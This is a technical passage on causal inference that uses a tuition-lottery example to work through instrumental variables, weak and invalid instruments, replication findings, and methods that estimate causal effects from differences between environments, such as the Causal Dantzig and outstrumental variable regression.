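| Range of k | Slope with smallest worst case | Its worst case | Worst case of slope 1.67 | Worst case of slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 5 |
| −1 to 2 | 1.5 | 3.75 | 4.67 | 5 |
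| −2 to 2 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| −3 to 2 | 0.5 | 7.75 | 15.33 | 10 |

If k may be anywhere from −2 to 2 (the third row), the structural slope is the safest choice because the range is symmetric around zero, so the bias could be equally large in either direction. The structural slope is not safer under a change in k just because it is causal. If k can only shrink towards zero, the confounded slope is safest, even though the confounding might disappear entirely. If k could fall to −3, a slope of 0.5 is safer than either.

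The first row also shows a weakness of worst-case risk. Scores are hardest to predict at k = 2, where family background adds the most variation, so the worst case is at k = 2 for both the naive and the structural slopes. Minimising worst-case risk means fitting the line for k = 2. An analyst might care more about how much more error each line has than the best line available in the new system. By that measure, the naive and structural slopes are equally bad over the range from 0 to 2, each adding up to 1.33 of extra error, while a slope of 1.33 adds at most 0.33.

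An analyst who can put probabilities on the values of k can instead minimise the average error. The best slope is then 1 plus a third of the average k, which is again 1.33 if k is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The structural slope is best on average only if k averages zero.

### When the confounder or the outcome shifts

When every family becomes one unit better off, as in the earlier table of shifts, the old fit predicts better than the structural slope. Rothenhäusler and colleagues use such a shift to object to using causal coefficients for prediction. The analyst in their example already knows the true coefficient, so estimation error cannot explain its worse predictions.

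A shift in the outcome itself does not favour f either. If the new school system sets an easier test and every child scores three points higher, both predictors are three points too low on average. The structural slope's error rises from 5 to 14 and the old fit's from 3.67 to 12.67, so the old fit's advantage is unchanged.

The objection limits the sense in which a causal model can be called robust, but it does not weaken the case for using f to predict the effect of setting X. In both examples, one more unit of tuition still raises a score by one point.

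### A decision procedure

1. **Ask whether anyone will set X.** If the fit will guide a decision about X, estimate f, however well the naive fit predicts. Then ask what f depends on that might differ in the new environment, including people's expectations. If the answer is worrying, run a small trial there before acting on a large scale.

2. **If the task is only prediction, try to get outcomes from the new environment.** With a single covariate, refitting the line on 100 new children adds only about 0.07 to the lowest error a line could have if k is still 2. Choosing wrongly between the naive and the structural slopes adds 1.33. With too many covariates to refit, use the new outcomes to compare the existing predictors. On 100 children, that difference of 1.33 has a standard error of about 0.5 if nothing has changed and 0.3 if k has fallen to zero.

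3. **Without new outcomes, write down what is likely to change.** The table gives the better predictor for each kind of change, assuming that the others do not occur.

| Expected change | Predictor to use |
|---|---|
| None, or one that leaves more than half of the bias in place | Naive fit |
| Someone assigns X without regard to H | Structural function |
| A policy adds a known amount to everyone's X | Naive fit for the original amount, structural function for the addition |
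| X may move by a large and unknown amount | Structural function, if it is known over the new range |
| The average of H changes | Naive fit |
| The effect of H on Y weakens but keeps its sign | Naive fit if more than half of the effect is likely to remain, otherwise the structural function |
| The effect of H on Y may reverse completely | Structural function |
| f itself changes | Neither, without new outcomes or a model of what f depends on |

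4. **If several changes are possible, calculate the error of each candidate under all of them.** Include a slope between the naive and the structural ones, since it often does better than both. Choose by the worst case if one large failure would be very costly, and by the average if errors in different places can offset each other. Extend the list a little beyond what seems likely before settling on anything other than f, because a predictor tuned to a short list can fail just outside it.

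## Estimating the structural function with an instrument

Least squares won't estimate the structural function when there is a hidden confounder. The most direct solution is to assign X at random. If that isn't possible, an instrument such as the tuition lottery may work instead. The use of instruments goes back to a 1928 book on tariffs by the economist Philip Wright.

### Three conditions, checked on the tuition lottery

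**Relevance.** The instrument must be related to X. Lottery winners get two more units of tuition than losers on average, which an analyst can confirm from the data.

The instrument must be independent of the hidden confounder. The coin toss guarantees this, but independence would fail if losers could enter again, because determined parents would then win more often. Comparing the entrance test scores of winners and losers could reveal such a problem.

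The **exclusion** condition requires that the instrument affect Y only through X. Choosing lottery winners by coin toss does not guarantee this. If teachers moved winners into a better class, for example, winning would also raise scores through the class. One check is to compare winners and losers among children whose tuition the lottery cannot change, such as those in villages without tutors. If winners score higher there too, exclusion fails.

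With only one instrument, we cannot directly test independence or exclusion from the data. Even a valid lottery can have a nonzero coefficient when we regress the score on both tuition and the lottery result, so checking whether that coefficient is zero does not show whether the lottery is valid. In the tuition model the coefficient is −1 because, among children with the same hours, the winners tend to come from less advantaged families. They needed less help from home to reach those hours. *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* (Lal, Lockhart and colleagues, 2023) describes this check as flawed.

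Most instruments are not assigned by lottery. *Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Regression through Stochastic Approximate Gradients* (Fonseca, Peixoto and Saporito, 2024) gives the example of changes in compulsory schooling laws as an instrument for years of education. Of the 70 designs that Lal and colleagues examined, 12 used a randomised experiment and 42 relied on a theoretical argument for the instrument. One of the 42 used rainfall around election day as an instrument for how people voted. Rain may be as good as random, but researchers have found several ways it affects politics, so exclusion is doubtful.

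### From a ratio to two stages

Let Y = bX + e, where e is the structural error, and take the covariance of both sides with the instrument A:

Cov(A, Y) = b Cov(A, X) + Cov(A, e)

Independence and exclusion make the last term zero, and relevance allows us to divide by Cov(A, X):

b = Cov(A, Y)/Cov(A, X)

In the tuition example, both covariances are 1, so their ratio is 1, which is the true slope. For a lottery with two results, the ratio is the difference in average scores between winners and losers divided by the difference in their average tuition. Winners score two points higher on average and have two more units of tuition, so the ratio is again 1. Family background does not affect either difference because it is the same on average in both groups.

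Two-stage least squares gives the same answer and also works with several instruments:

1. Regress X on the instrument and keep the predicted values. Here the prediction is +1 for every winner and −1 for every loser.
2. Regress Y on the predicted values. The slope is 1.

The first stage keeps only the variation in tuition that the lottery caused, which makes the slope estimate less precise. With 100 children, the instrumental slope has a standard error of about 0.22, twice that of the naive slope. A typical 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 1.44, which is wide but includes the true slope, whereas the naive interval of 1.45 to 1.88 does not. This imprecision adds about 0.15 to the mean squared error of predictions. Running the two regressions by hand gives the right slope but the wrong standard error (0.33 here), because the second regression calculates residuals from predicted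 rather than actual tuition.

### Curved functions

Suppose f may be a curve, and let Z be an instrument that can take many values. The structural error averages zero at every value of Z, so averaging Y = f(X) + e gives

E[Y|Z] = E[f(X)|Z]

The analyst can estimate the left side by regressing Y on Z. On the right side, f appears only as an average over the values of X that occur at a given Z, so the analyst has to work backwards from these averages to f. Putting the predicted X into a curve isn't enough, because the average of a function of X can differ from the function evaluated at the average X. Among lottery winners, for example, the average of X² is 3, but the square of the average X is 1.

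A common method is to write f as a weighted sum of simple functions, such as x, x² and x³. The first stage predicts each of these functions from Z, and the second regresses Y on the predictions to find the weights.

For this to have a single answer, the instrument must satisfy completeness, which means that the only function of X that averages zero at every value of Z is zero itself. The tuition lottery does not satisfy this condition, because X² averages 3 among both winners and losers, so x² − 3 averages zero in both groups. The curve x + c(x² − 3) therefore fits the lottery data exactly as well as the true line for any c. A lottery with two results can determine at most two numbers, which is enough for a straight line but not for a curve of unrestricted shape.

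*Nonparametric Instrumental Regression via Kernel Methods is Minimax Optimal* notes that the equation often has more than one solution in practice, so it estimates the smallest one. That solution is unique but may not be the true function. If we measure a function's size by its average square, the smallest solution for the lottery is an S-shaped curve, even though f is a straight line.

### Why small errors become large ones

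Even when completeness holds, the equation is ill-posed, so tiny errors in E[Y|Z] can produce huge errors in f. Suppose the lottery's prizes follow a bell curve, so that children with prize z have hours spread around z with variance 2. If f contains a wave, averaging over this spread flattens it. To recover f, the analyst has to magnify the wave again, which also magnifies any error in E[Y|Z].

| Wave in f | Height left after averaging | Error in f from an error of 0.01 in the average |
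|---|---|---|
| sin(x) | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| sin(2x) | 0.018 | 0.55 |
| sin(3x) | 0.00012 | 81 |

Regularisation limits the damage by minimising the average of (Y − E[f(X)|Z])² plus a penalty on large or rapidly changing functions f. If the penalty is 0.01 times the squared height of each wave, an error of 0.01 at sin(2x) becomes 0.018 instead of 0.55. But the estimate also keeps only 3 percent of any real sin(2x) wave in f, compared with 93 percent of any sin(x) wave. Bu and Gretton (2026), in *Perturbative methods for non-parametric instrumental variable*, warn that such estimates can be too smooth to capture complex relations. An instrumental curve is therefore better evidence about the broad shape of f than about its details.

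The size of the penalty has to be chosen by validation, but the usual validation error, which compares held-out outcomes with f(X), would favour the confounded fit. The outcomes should instead be compared with E[f(X)|Z]. In the tuition example, this error is lower for the structural slope (11) than for the naive slope (11.44), as it should be, while the usual error is higher for the structural slope (5) than for the naive slope (3.67).

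### Control functions

Another method uses the instrument to construct a stand-in for the hidden confounder. The analyst regresses X on the instrument, keeps the residual V, and then regresses Y on both X and V. In the tuition example, V is H + v, the part of a child's tuition that the lottery does not explain. At any given V, the remaining variation in tuition comes from the lottery, so the slope on X is 1. The slope on V is also 1 and reflects the confounding. Adjusting for the lottery result instead of V would give a slope on X of 2.

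In linear models this is mathematically the same as two-stage least squares. For curves, *TabCF* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the leftover with the rank of a child's hours among children with the same lottery result. It then averages the predicted score at each number of hours over all ranks. This gives both the average and the whole distribution of the scores that would follow if someone set X.

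The method also requires that hours rise steadily with a single hidden influence, so that the rank captures it. Every rank must also occur at every value of X. The two-result lottery fails again here, because a child with zero hours can only be at the 24th percentile among winners or the 76th among losers. The analyst would have to guess the results for other ranks by assuming a form for the curve. Boosted control functions adapt this approach to prediction in new environments.

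### Learning the features

Choosing the simple functions in advance works poorly when X is complicated, such as an image. In 2020 Xu and colleagues used neural networks to learn these functions. One network turns X into a set of features, and another turns Z into features that predict those of X. Training alternates between the two stages. The first improves the predictions, and the second changes the features of X so that the predictions fit Y better. The first stage must then run again because the features it predicts have changed.

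The main benchmark simulates airline ticket sales. Sales depend on price, the time of year and seven types of customer, while a hidden influence affects both price and sales. The fuel price is the instrument. In a harder version, an image of a handwritten digit replaces the customer type. The new method had lower errors than three earlier ones in both versions, and the strength of the hidden confounding made no significant difference to any of the methods.

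In another test, X was a 4,096-pixel picture of a heart. The heart's vertical position was the hidden confounder, and its size, rotation and horizontal position were the instruments. The new method again did best, and one earlier method gave no meaningful predictions. The instruments in all these simulations were valid by construction, so the results show how well the methods fit f once an analyst has a valid instrument.

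### What 2025 and 2026 have added

Theorists have worked out how fast the error in f can fall as the sample grows. *Nonparametric Instrumental Regression via Kernel Methods is Minimax Optimal* shows that a kernel version of two-stage least squares achieves the best possible worst-case rate. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Regression with Observed Covariates*, study the more common case where the analyst has also measured covariates. They prove a rate for one kernel method and a limit that no method can beat. Both lie between the rates for instrumental and ordinary regression, but the method's rate is slower than the limit, and the researchers trace the gap to how the method sets its kernel widths. They also warn that adding the measured covariates to both X and Z in the older kernel method can keep its estimate from converging to f, even with unlimited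 data.

The problem gets harder when X has many dimensions relative to the sample size. Bu and Gretton add corrections borrowed from physics that restore some of what regularisation suppresses. The corrections reduced the error by up to 99 percent in the hardest high-dimensional cases they tested, but made little difference with the widely used Gaussian kernel.

Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on many synthetic datasets. They take a whole new dataset as input and make predictions without further training. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that existing models of one leading type had learned only to predict, not to estimate causal effects. Given confounded data, such a model will estimate E[Y|X] very well. TabCF instead uses a tabular foundation model for both steps of the control function approach, first to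 find the ranks and then to predict Y from X and rank. In six simulated settings, it was among the best methods for estimating the average outcome and clearly beat two rivals for estimating the quantiles. All six settings met the condition that every rank occurs at every X.

*Conformal Prediction for Nonparametric Instrumental Regression* (Kato, 2026) puts prediction intervals around an instrumental fit to show how far individual outcomes are likely to fall from the estimate of f. The analyst estimates f on part of the data, measures the errors on the rest, and sets the interval's width from those errors. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee useful intervals with exactly the right coverage at every value of the instrument, so Kato's guarantee covers a chosen set of changes in the instrument's distribution, such as a larger share of lottery winners. It does not cover a change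 in how strongly family background affects scores. The intervals can also be wide. In the tuition example, a 90 percent interval extends about 3.7 points either side of the structural line, compared with 3.2 for the naive line.

*Distribution-free predictive inference with instrumental variables* (Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) uses instruments for a different problem, in which some outcomes are missing for reasons related to their values.

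### Comparing the naive and instrumental slopes

The Hausman test for hidden confounding, which the economist Jerry Hausman proposed in 1978, needs a valid instrument. It divides the squared gap between the two slopes by the difference in their variances:

(naive slope − instrumental slope)²/(variance of instrumental slope − variance of naive slope)

Without confounding, both slopes estimate the same number, and in large samples this statistic exceeds 3.84 5 percent of the time. In the tuition example with 100 children, the gap is 0.67 with a standard error of about 0.19, so the statistic is about 12. Equivalently, one can test whether the coefficient on V in the control function regression is zero.

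A large gap between the naive and instrumental slopes can also arise without confounding. Random errors in recording X flatten only the naive slope. An invalid instrument or effects that differ between people can also create a gap.

A small gap does not prove that the naive fit is sound. Suppose the lottery changes tuition by only 0.1 units for each unit of A, because the prize is a single free lesson. With unlimited data, the naive slope would be about 2 and the instrumental slope would be 1. But with 100 children, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 2.2, so the test will usually fail to detect the true gap of 1.

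### When the instrument is weak and slightly invalid

Now suppose that winning this small prize also encourages children, so that A affects the score directly by 0.1:

X = 0.1A + H + v

Y = X + 2H + 0.1A + w

Cov(A, Y) is 0.2 and Cov(A, X) is 0.1, so the instrumental slope is 2. The naive slope is also exactly 2. Both are twice the true value, but because they are equal, the Hausman test has no difference to detect, however many children take part. An analyst could easily take this agreement as evidence that the slopes are correct.

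The general formula for the slope with unlimited data is

instrumental slope = b + Cov(A, e)/Cov(A, X)

A weak instrument makes the denominator small, which magnifies any violation in the numerator. With the original, stronger lottery, the same encouragement would give a slope of 1.1. Doubling the encouragement to 0.2 with the weak lottery would give a slope of 3, which is worse than the naive slope.

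If the analyst can put limits on the violation, the formula also gives a range for b. If the direct effect is between −0.1 and 0.1, the weak lottery's data are consistent with slopes from 1 to 3. With the same limits, a valid lottery of the original strength would give a range from 0.9 to 1.1. *Possibilistic Instrumental Variable Regression with Potentially Invalid Instruments* (Steiner, Houssineau and Steel, 2026) presents a formal method for drawing conclusions from a stated set of violations, even with only one instrument.

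An analyst with several instruments can check whether they all imply the same slope. Lal and colleagues caution that this over-identification test often has little power. It also cannot detect a bias that all the instruments share.

### Diagnosing a weak instrument

A weak instrument causes problems even if it is valid. In a small sample, chance differences between winners and losers can outweigh the lottery's effect on their tuition. The estimates then become erratic and tend towards the naive slope, and the usual confidence intervals can be misleading.

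The standard diagnostic is the first-stage F-statistic, which compares the instrument's effect on X with its sampling error. It is about 50 in the tuition example with 100 children. With the weak lottery, reaching the usual minimum of 10 would take about 2,000 children. That minimum comes from simulations with independent errors. It is meant to keep the bias below a tenth of the naive bias and the false positive rate of a nominal 5 percent test below 15 percent.

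Researchers disagree about whether an F of 10 is enough. Lal and colleagues cite a 2022 result that the usual test needs an F of 104.7 to guarantee a 5 percent false positive rate. They also cite a 2023 paper arguing that conventional methods are reliable with one instrument and independent errors. When cases come in groups, such as children in the same school, the analyst should use a version of F that accounts for the grouping, because the ordinary one often overstates the instrument's strength.

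The Anderson-Rubin test does not require a minimum F. For each candidate slope b, the analyst computes Y − bX and tests whether it is related to the instrument. It should be unrelated at the true slope, so the confidence interval consists of every b for which the test detects no relationship. If the instrument is too weak to be informative, the interval is infinitely wide, which would happen in about nine out of ten samples of 100 children from the weak lottery.

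None of these diagnostics detects an invalid instrument. With two million children, the weak lottery would have an F of about 10,000, but if winning also encouraged children by 0.1, the estimated slope would still be 2.

### Whose effect the instrument measures

So far, we have assumed that tuition has the same effect on every child. Suppose instead that a unit of tuition adds 1.5 points for the poorer half of children and 0.5 for the richer half. Poor families who win the free lessons use them as extra tuition, while rich families who win use them to replace lessons they were already buying. Winning therefore changes the hours of tuition only for poor children, so the instrumental slope is 1.5, although the average effect across all children is 1.

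The estimate of 1.5 is right for a policy that gives more free lessons to poor children, but too high for one that gives every child more hours. Another valid instrument might change the hours of richer children and give an estimate of 0.5. The two instruments would then fail an over-identification test even though both are valid. More generally, the instrumental slope is a weighted average of the effects on people whose X the instrument changes, as long as the instrument does not raise X for some people and lower it for others. Before applying the estimate in a new environment, an analyst should ask who responded to the instrument and whether the new policy will reach similar people.

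### What replications have found

Lal and colleagues looked for every article in three leading political science journals from 2010 to 2022 that used an instrument for a single covariate as a main strategy. They found 114 and could reproduce a main estimate in 67, which contained 70 designs. In 68 of the 70, the instrumental estimate was larger in magnitude than the naive one. The median ratio of the instrumental estimate to the naive one was 3.4, and the ratio was above 5 in about a third of the designs. This is odd because researchers often used an instrument because they worried that the naive estimate was too large. Only 21 percent said they expected it to be too small.

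| | 12 experimental designs | 58 observational designs |
|---|---|---|
| Median F, allowing for grouped cases | 67.7 | 53.5 |
| Median ratio of instrumental to naive estimate | 2.19 | 3.61 |
| Ratio above 10 | 0% | 21% |
| Not significant at 5 percent, original analysis | 25% | 7% |
| Not significant at 5 percent, Anderson-Rubin test | 42% | 12% |

The ratio was larger where the instrument was weaker in observational designs, but not in experimental ones. Lal and colleagues think the main cause is a combination of weak and invalid instruments, as in the lottery with the small prize. Selective publication probably contributes, since the median instrumental estimate had a standard error 3.8 times that of the naive one, so it needed to be much larger to reach significance. Differing effects could explain part of the gap, but they calculate that the effects would have to vary implausibly widely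 to explain all of it.

They also cite a 2022 study by Alwyn Young, which found that instrumental estimates were more sensitive to outliers than naive ones and more uncertain than the usual tests indicated.

Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, used an AI system to extend the political science work to 92 studies and 215 specifications. The median ratio was 3.0. As before, the ratio rose as instruments weakened in observational designs but not in experimental ones.

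Evidence from finance is similar. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used AI agents to reanalyse 324 papers that reuse 13 natural experiments, varying the choices that an analyst might reasonably make. On average, only 25 percent of the alternative analyses supported a paper's claim about the direction of an effect. The agents reproduced claims based on instruments less often than average, and fewer of the alternative analyses of those claims gave an effect with the published sign.

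## Estimating the structural function from differences between environments

An analyst who has no trustworthy instrument may still have data from several environments. Even if the naive slopes differ between these environments, the slopes alone are not enough to determine the structural slope.

By the omitted-variable formula, the fitted slope in each environment is the structural slope b plus that environment's bias. The three school systems with k = 2, 1 and −2 have fitted slopes of 1.67, 1.33 and 0.33. These slopes are consistent with b = 1 and biases of 0.67, 0.33 and −0.67. They are equally consistent with b = 0 and biases of 1.67, 1.33 and 0.33, or with any other value of b. The three slopes give three equations in four unknowns, which are b and the three biases. Each additional system adds one equation and one unknown bias, so adding systems never determines b. Averaging the slopes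 recovers b only if the biases average to zero.

To get further, the analyst has to assume something about how the biases are related. Methods differ in what they assume stays the same across environments.

### When the confounding stays the same

The Causal Dantzig, a method from Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*, assumes that the covariance of X with the structural error e is the same in every environment, while the variance of X changes. In each environment

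Cov(X, Y) = b Var(X) + Cov(X, e)

If the last term is the same in two environments, subtracting one equation from the other removes it:

b = (difference in Cov(X, Y))/(difference in Var(X))

In the tuition example, Var(X) is 3 and Cov(X, Y) is 5. In a second school system that has no lottery but is otherwise identical, the variance is 2 and the covariance is 4. Dividing the difference in covariance by the difference in variance gives (5 − 4)/(3 − 2) = 1, which is the true slope, whereas the naive slopes are 1.67 and 2. The extra variation in tuition in the first system comes entirely from the lottery, and the method isolates it without any record of who won.

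The system itself could not serve as an ordinary instrument here, because average tuition is the same in both systems and calculating the estimate would require dividing by zero. The Causal Dantzig also works better with many covariates, because two environments can be enough for any number of them, provided that something shifts each one. In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, only the second of three covariates affects the outcome, with a coefficient of 1, and the environments differ only in how much the covariates vary. With 1,000 cases from each of two environments, the estimates were −0.04, 1.00 and 0.03. Random errors in recording X also cause no problem if they are equally large in both environments, since they add the same amount to both variances.

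This approach requires a strong assumption, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues call crucial. The table compares the original school system, where the naive slope is 1.67, with four possible second systems. The true slope is 1 in all of them.

| How the second system differs | Its naive slope | Causal Dantzig estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No lottery | 2 | 1 |
| No lottery, and k = 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| k = 1 | 1.33 | undefined |
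| Variance of family background doubled | 2 | 3 |

The method fails if k, the effect of family background on scores, changes between environments, because Cov(X, e) is k times the covariance of tuition with family background. In the second row, Cov(X, e) falls from 2 to 1, and the estimate is further from the truth than either naive slope. If only k changes, the variance of tuition stays the same and the formula divides by zero. With real data, the two variances would differ slightly by chance, so the analyst would get an arbitrary and possibly very large estimate, with no warning that the method had failed.

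With three or more environments, the assumption can be partly tested. If it holds, plotting Cov(X, Y) against Var(X) gives points on a straight line with slope b. Points that clearly miss the line show that something else has changed. But a good fit to a line is only weak evidence for the assumption, because systems that differ only in the variance of family background also give points on a perfect line, with a slope of 3.

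The estimate is also imprecise. With 1,000 children in each of the first two systems, its standard error is about 0.18, roughly five times that of a naive slope from one system.

### Why searching for a constant relation can fail

Another family of methods looks for covariates whose relation to Y is the same in every environment. Such a search assumes that, for some subset of the covariates, the average outcome at given values of that subset does not depend on the environment (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*).

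This works well in their toy example, which has no hidden confounder. To put the example in terms of schools, suppose tuition affects the score, and the score affects a report grade that also depends on how generously teachers in that system mark. A regression on both covariates uses the grade because it carries information about the score. If generosity has a variance of 1 across the old systems and every other influence has a variance of 1, the grade gets a weight of one third. In a new system where teachers mark three units more generously than average, the predictions would be one point too high. The relation of score to tuition alone is the same in every system, so the search keeps tuition and drops the grade.

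Invariant causal prediction (2016) tests every subset of covariates in this way and reports the covariates common to every subset that passes. These are direct causes of Y, apart from a controlled chance of error, if there is no hidden confounding. Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out that when there is hidden confounding between Y and its causes, even the set of true causes can fail the test.

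Suppose several school systems differ only in the size of their lottery prizes, and the analyst has recorded each child's prize and hours of tuition. The relation of score to tuition alone changes from system to system, because the confounder accounts for less of the variation in tuition when prizes are larger. The search therefore rejects tuition alone, the true cause, but accepts the prize alone and the prize together with tuition. The prize is the only covariate in both accepted sets, so the method would identify it as the direct cause of scores and leave out tuition, even though the prize affects scores only through tuition.

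Under hidden confounding, a relation can be constant across environments without being the structural function. The regression on both covariates, for example, is also stable. It would predict scores well in another system with different prizes, with a mean squared error of 3 compared with 5 for the structural slope. But its slope for tuition is 2, because adjusting for the lottery amplifies the bias.

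Invariant risk minimisation, from 2019, avoids testing subsets. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a search for a representation of the covariates for which one predictor is the best possible in every environment. The structural function fails this requirement under hidden confounding, because in each environment a predictor that adds the local bias does better. With the slopes of 1.67, 1.33 and 0.33, no line that uses tuition is best in all three systems, so the only linear solution is to ignore tuition and predict the same score for everyone.

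### Using the change in the confounding itself

The Causal Dantzig cannot handle a change between environments in the hidden confounder's effect on the outcome. *Outstrumental Variable Regression* (Schur, Kühne and colleagues, 2026) uses this change to estimate the structural function. The method gets its name because the environment changes the equation for Y, whereas an instrument changes X.

Suppose schools give half of the children two hours of tuition, regardless of family background. Half of the families are advantaged (H = 1), and each of these buys one more hour. Children therefore have 0, 1, 2 or 3 hours, equally often, and H is 0, 1, 0 and 1 respectively. Each hour adds one point to the score. Family advantage adds 2 points in one school system and 4 in another. The analyst sees only hours and scores.

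| Hours | Average H (hidden) | Average score where k = 2 | Average score where k = 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 2 |

The naive slopes are 1.4 and 1.8. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the average score at each number of hours, separately in each system.
2. Subtract one set of averages from the other. The effect of tuition is the same in both systems, so it cancels. What remains is called the contrast, and here it is (4 − 2) times the average of H.
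3. Regress the score on hours while adjusting for the contrast and the system. This compares only children who have the same contrast and belong to the same system.

Children with 0 and 2 hours each have a contrast of 0. Their average scores are 0 and 2 in both systems, which gives a slope of 1. Children with 1 and 3 hours each have a contrast of 2. Their average scores rise from 3 to 5 in one system and from 5 to 7 in the other, so the slope is again 1.

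The analyst never learns the size of the bias or either value of k, but the contrast shows which hours share the same bias, and the bias cancels when those hours are compared. Data from one system would not be enough, because the bias could then have any shape, and scores of 0, 3, 2 and 5 would be compatible with any structural slope.

When there are more than two environments, the analyst picks one as a reference and subtracts its fit from each of the others, which gives several contrasts to adjust for together. The method allows the average of Y to differ between environments for reasons unrelated to X. If one school system sets an easier test and every child scores three points higher, the contrast rises by three at every value of X, and comparisons between those values stay the same. However, the effect of X must be a straight line with the same slope in every environment, and every value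 of X must be possible in all of them.

If the slope differed by half a point per hour between the two systems, the contrasts in the example would be 0, 2.5, 1 and 3.5. Each number of hours would have a different contrast, so the analyst would have no matching pair to compare. The analyst could see the failure in this example, but it won't be visible in every case.

### The two conditions

Schur and colleagues prove that the method recovers the structural slope under two conditions. The first, the inclusion restriction, is that cases with the same contrast must have the same confounding bias in the reference environment. The second, positivity, is that X must still vary among cases with the same contrast and environment. In the example, the variance of hours is 1.25 overall and 1 within these groups, so most of the variation remains.

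An analyst can use the data to check whether positivity is plausible by estimating the contrast and seeing how much X varies when the contrast is held fixed. Observational data cannot verify the inclusion restriction, which concerns the hidden part of the outcome.

The restriction fails if some of the confounding does not change between environments. Suppose motivated children also take more tuition, and this adds 0.3 points per hour to the fitted scores in both systems. That bias cancels in step 2 along with the true effect, so the contrast is unchanged and the method returns 1.3. If none of the confounding changes, the contrast is zero everywhere and the method returns the naive slope.

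Two environments are usually too few when there are several hidden confounders, because the single difference between their fits can't separate the shapes of the biases that the confounders produce. An exception is when one environment has no confounding. Subtracting its fit from another environment's fit gives the entire bias in that other environment, however many confounders produce it. The analyst doesn't need to know which environment is unconfounded.

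A mild violation causes a limited error. For a single covariate, the error in the slope is at most δ/√V, where δ is the typical size of the variation in the reference bias that the contrast does not explain, and V is the variance of X that remains after adjustment. In the example with motivated children, δ is 0.3 and V is 1, so the bound is 0.3, which equals the actual error. If V were only 0.01, the same δ would allow an error of 3. Violations can therefore cause larger errors when little variation in X remains, much as they can with a weak instrument.

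### Why the method fails on the tuition example

In the original tuition example with bell-curve lottery prizes, average family background at x units of tuition is x/3, and so is the contrast between systems with k = 2 and k = 1. Each amount of tuition has its own contrast, so holding the contrast fixed also holds tuition fixed. The inclusion restriction is satisfied, but positivity fails completely. With a coin-toss lottery, the graph of the contrast against tuition bends a little but still rises everywhere, so the method fails for the same reason.

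This will be common with a single covariate, since a hidden cause that raises X will often be higher on average at every higher value of X. The example with two-hour blocks avoids this because average H goes up and down as hours increase. The problem is less severe with several covariates, because different combinations of them can share the same contrast. But Schur and colleagues note that if the average of H is a linear function of the covariates and the contrast recovers it, no variation remains in the direction that carries the confounding.

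The analyst can also cause the failure by using straight-line fits in step 1. In the example with blocks, the fitted lines would have slopes of 1.4 and 1.8. Their difference would be a line with slope 0.4, so the contrast would again be different for every number of hours.

Sampling error creates a similar problem even with flexible fits. The estimated contrasts at 0 and 2 hours will never be exactly equal, so an exact comparison would find no matches. Smoothed OVR, the practical version of the method, estimates the contrast on two halves of the data and uses the difference between the two estimates to gauge the estimation error. It then adds random noise of about that size to the contrast, so that children with nearly equal contrasts count as comparable. In simulations with 10,000 cases, this noise reduced the error in the coefficients by about 21 percent.

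Across six simulated settings, Smoothed OVR had the lowest average error of the methods compared when there were more than 2,000 cases. Three of the settings were not designed to satisfy the inclusion restriction. The other methods included least squares and anchor regression, which do not use changes in the outcome equation.

### The KuaiRand test

The test on real data uses KuaiRand, a set of records from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou. The app's usual recommender system chose some of the videos users saw, and others were drawn at random from a pool of candidates. These two selection methods are the environments. The covariates are six attributes of a video, including its length, age and number of tags, and the outcome is the logarithm of watch time.

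Under the usual policy, the recommender shows each user videos that the user is predicted to like. If it shows long videos mainly to patient users, longer videos will have longer watch times partly because of who is watching them. Under the random policy, the length of the videos shown does not depend on the user.

Schur and colleagues gave each method 80,079 interactions from each policy without saying which policy was which. They compared the estimated coefficients with those of an ordinary regression on 89,898 other interactions from the random policy. The table gives the average distance from these reference coefficients over ten random splits of the data.

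| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Smoothed OVR | 0.019 |
| Linear effect plus a neural network | 0.095 |
| Least squares with separate averages for each policy | 0.104 |
| Least squares | 0.129 |
| Anchor regression | 0.171 |

At least 35 percent of the variation in every combination of attributes remained after adjustment, so positivity does not seem to have been a problem.

The reference coefficients are not clean causal effects, as Schur and colleagues acknowledge, because the random policy randomises which video a user sees but not the attributes of the videos. A long video may also have a different subject or a more skilled maker than a short one, and the reference coefficient for length includes the effects of those differences. The result therefore shows that the method can remove the confounding due to the recommender, but not how watching time would change if someone made a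 given video longer.

The test is also favourable to the method because one of the two environments was free of the confounding in question, a special case in which the inclusion restriction holds most easily. An analyst who knew which half of the training data came from the random policy could have run an ordinary regression on that half. The harder and more typical case, where every environment is confounded, has so far been tested only in simulations.

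### Information beyond the average

Outstrumental Variable Regression uses only average outcomes, but the rest of the distribution can sometimes determine the slope when the averages can't. *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments* (Kivva, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) studies linear models with one covariate, one hidden confounder and two environments that differ in exactly one respect.

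To see the difficulty, let N = A + v stand for all the reasons for tuition other than family background. Then

X = N + H

Y = N + 3H + w

In the true model behind these equations, the structural slope is 1 and the hidden confounder H has an effect of 2. The same equations also result if the structural slope is 3 and the hidden confounder is N, with an effect of −2, so data from one system cannot show which model is true. Kivva and colleagues use this exchange of roles between N and H to prove that the slope is not identified if both distributions change between the environments.

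Now suppose that only k changes, from 2 to 1, so that Y = N + 2H + w in the second system. The structural slope is still 1 under the first reading, but it falls from 3 to 2 under the second. An analyst who is confident that the structural slope is the same in both systems can reject the second reading. Kivva and colleagues prove that the slope is then uniquely determined, provided that N does not follow a bell curve. They separate N from H using averages of higher powers of X and Y, known as higher moments.

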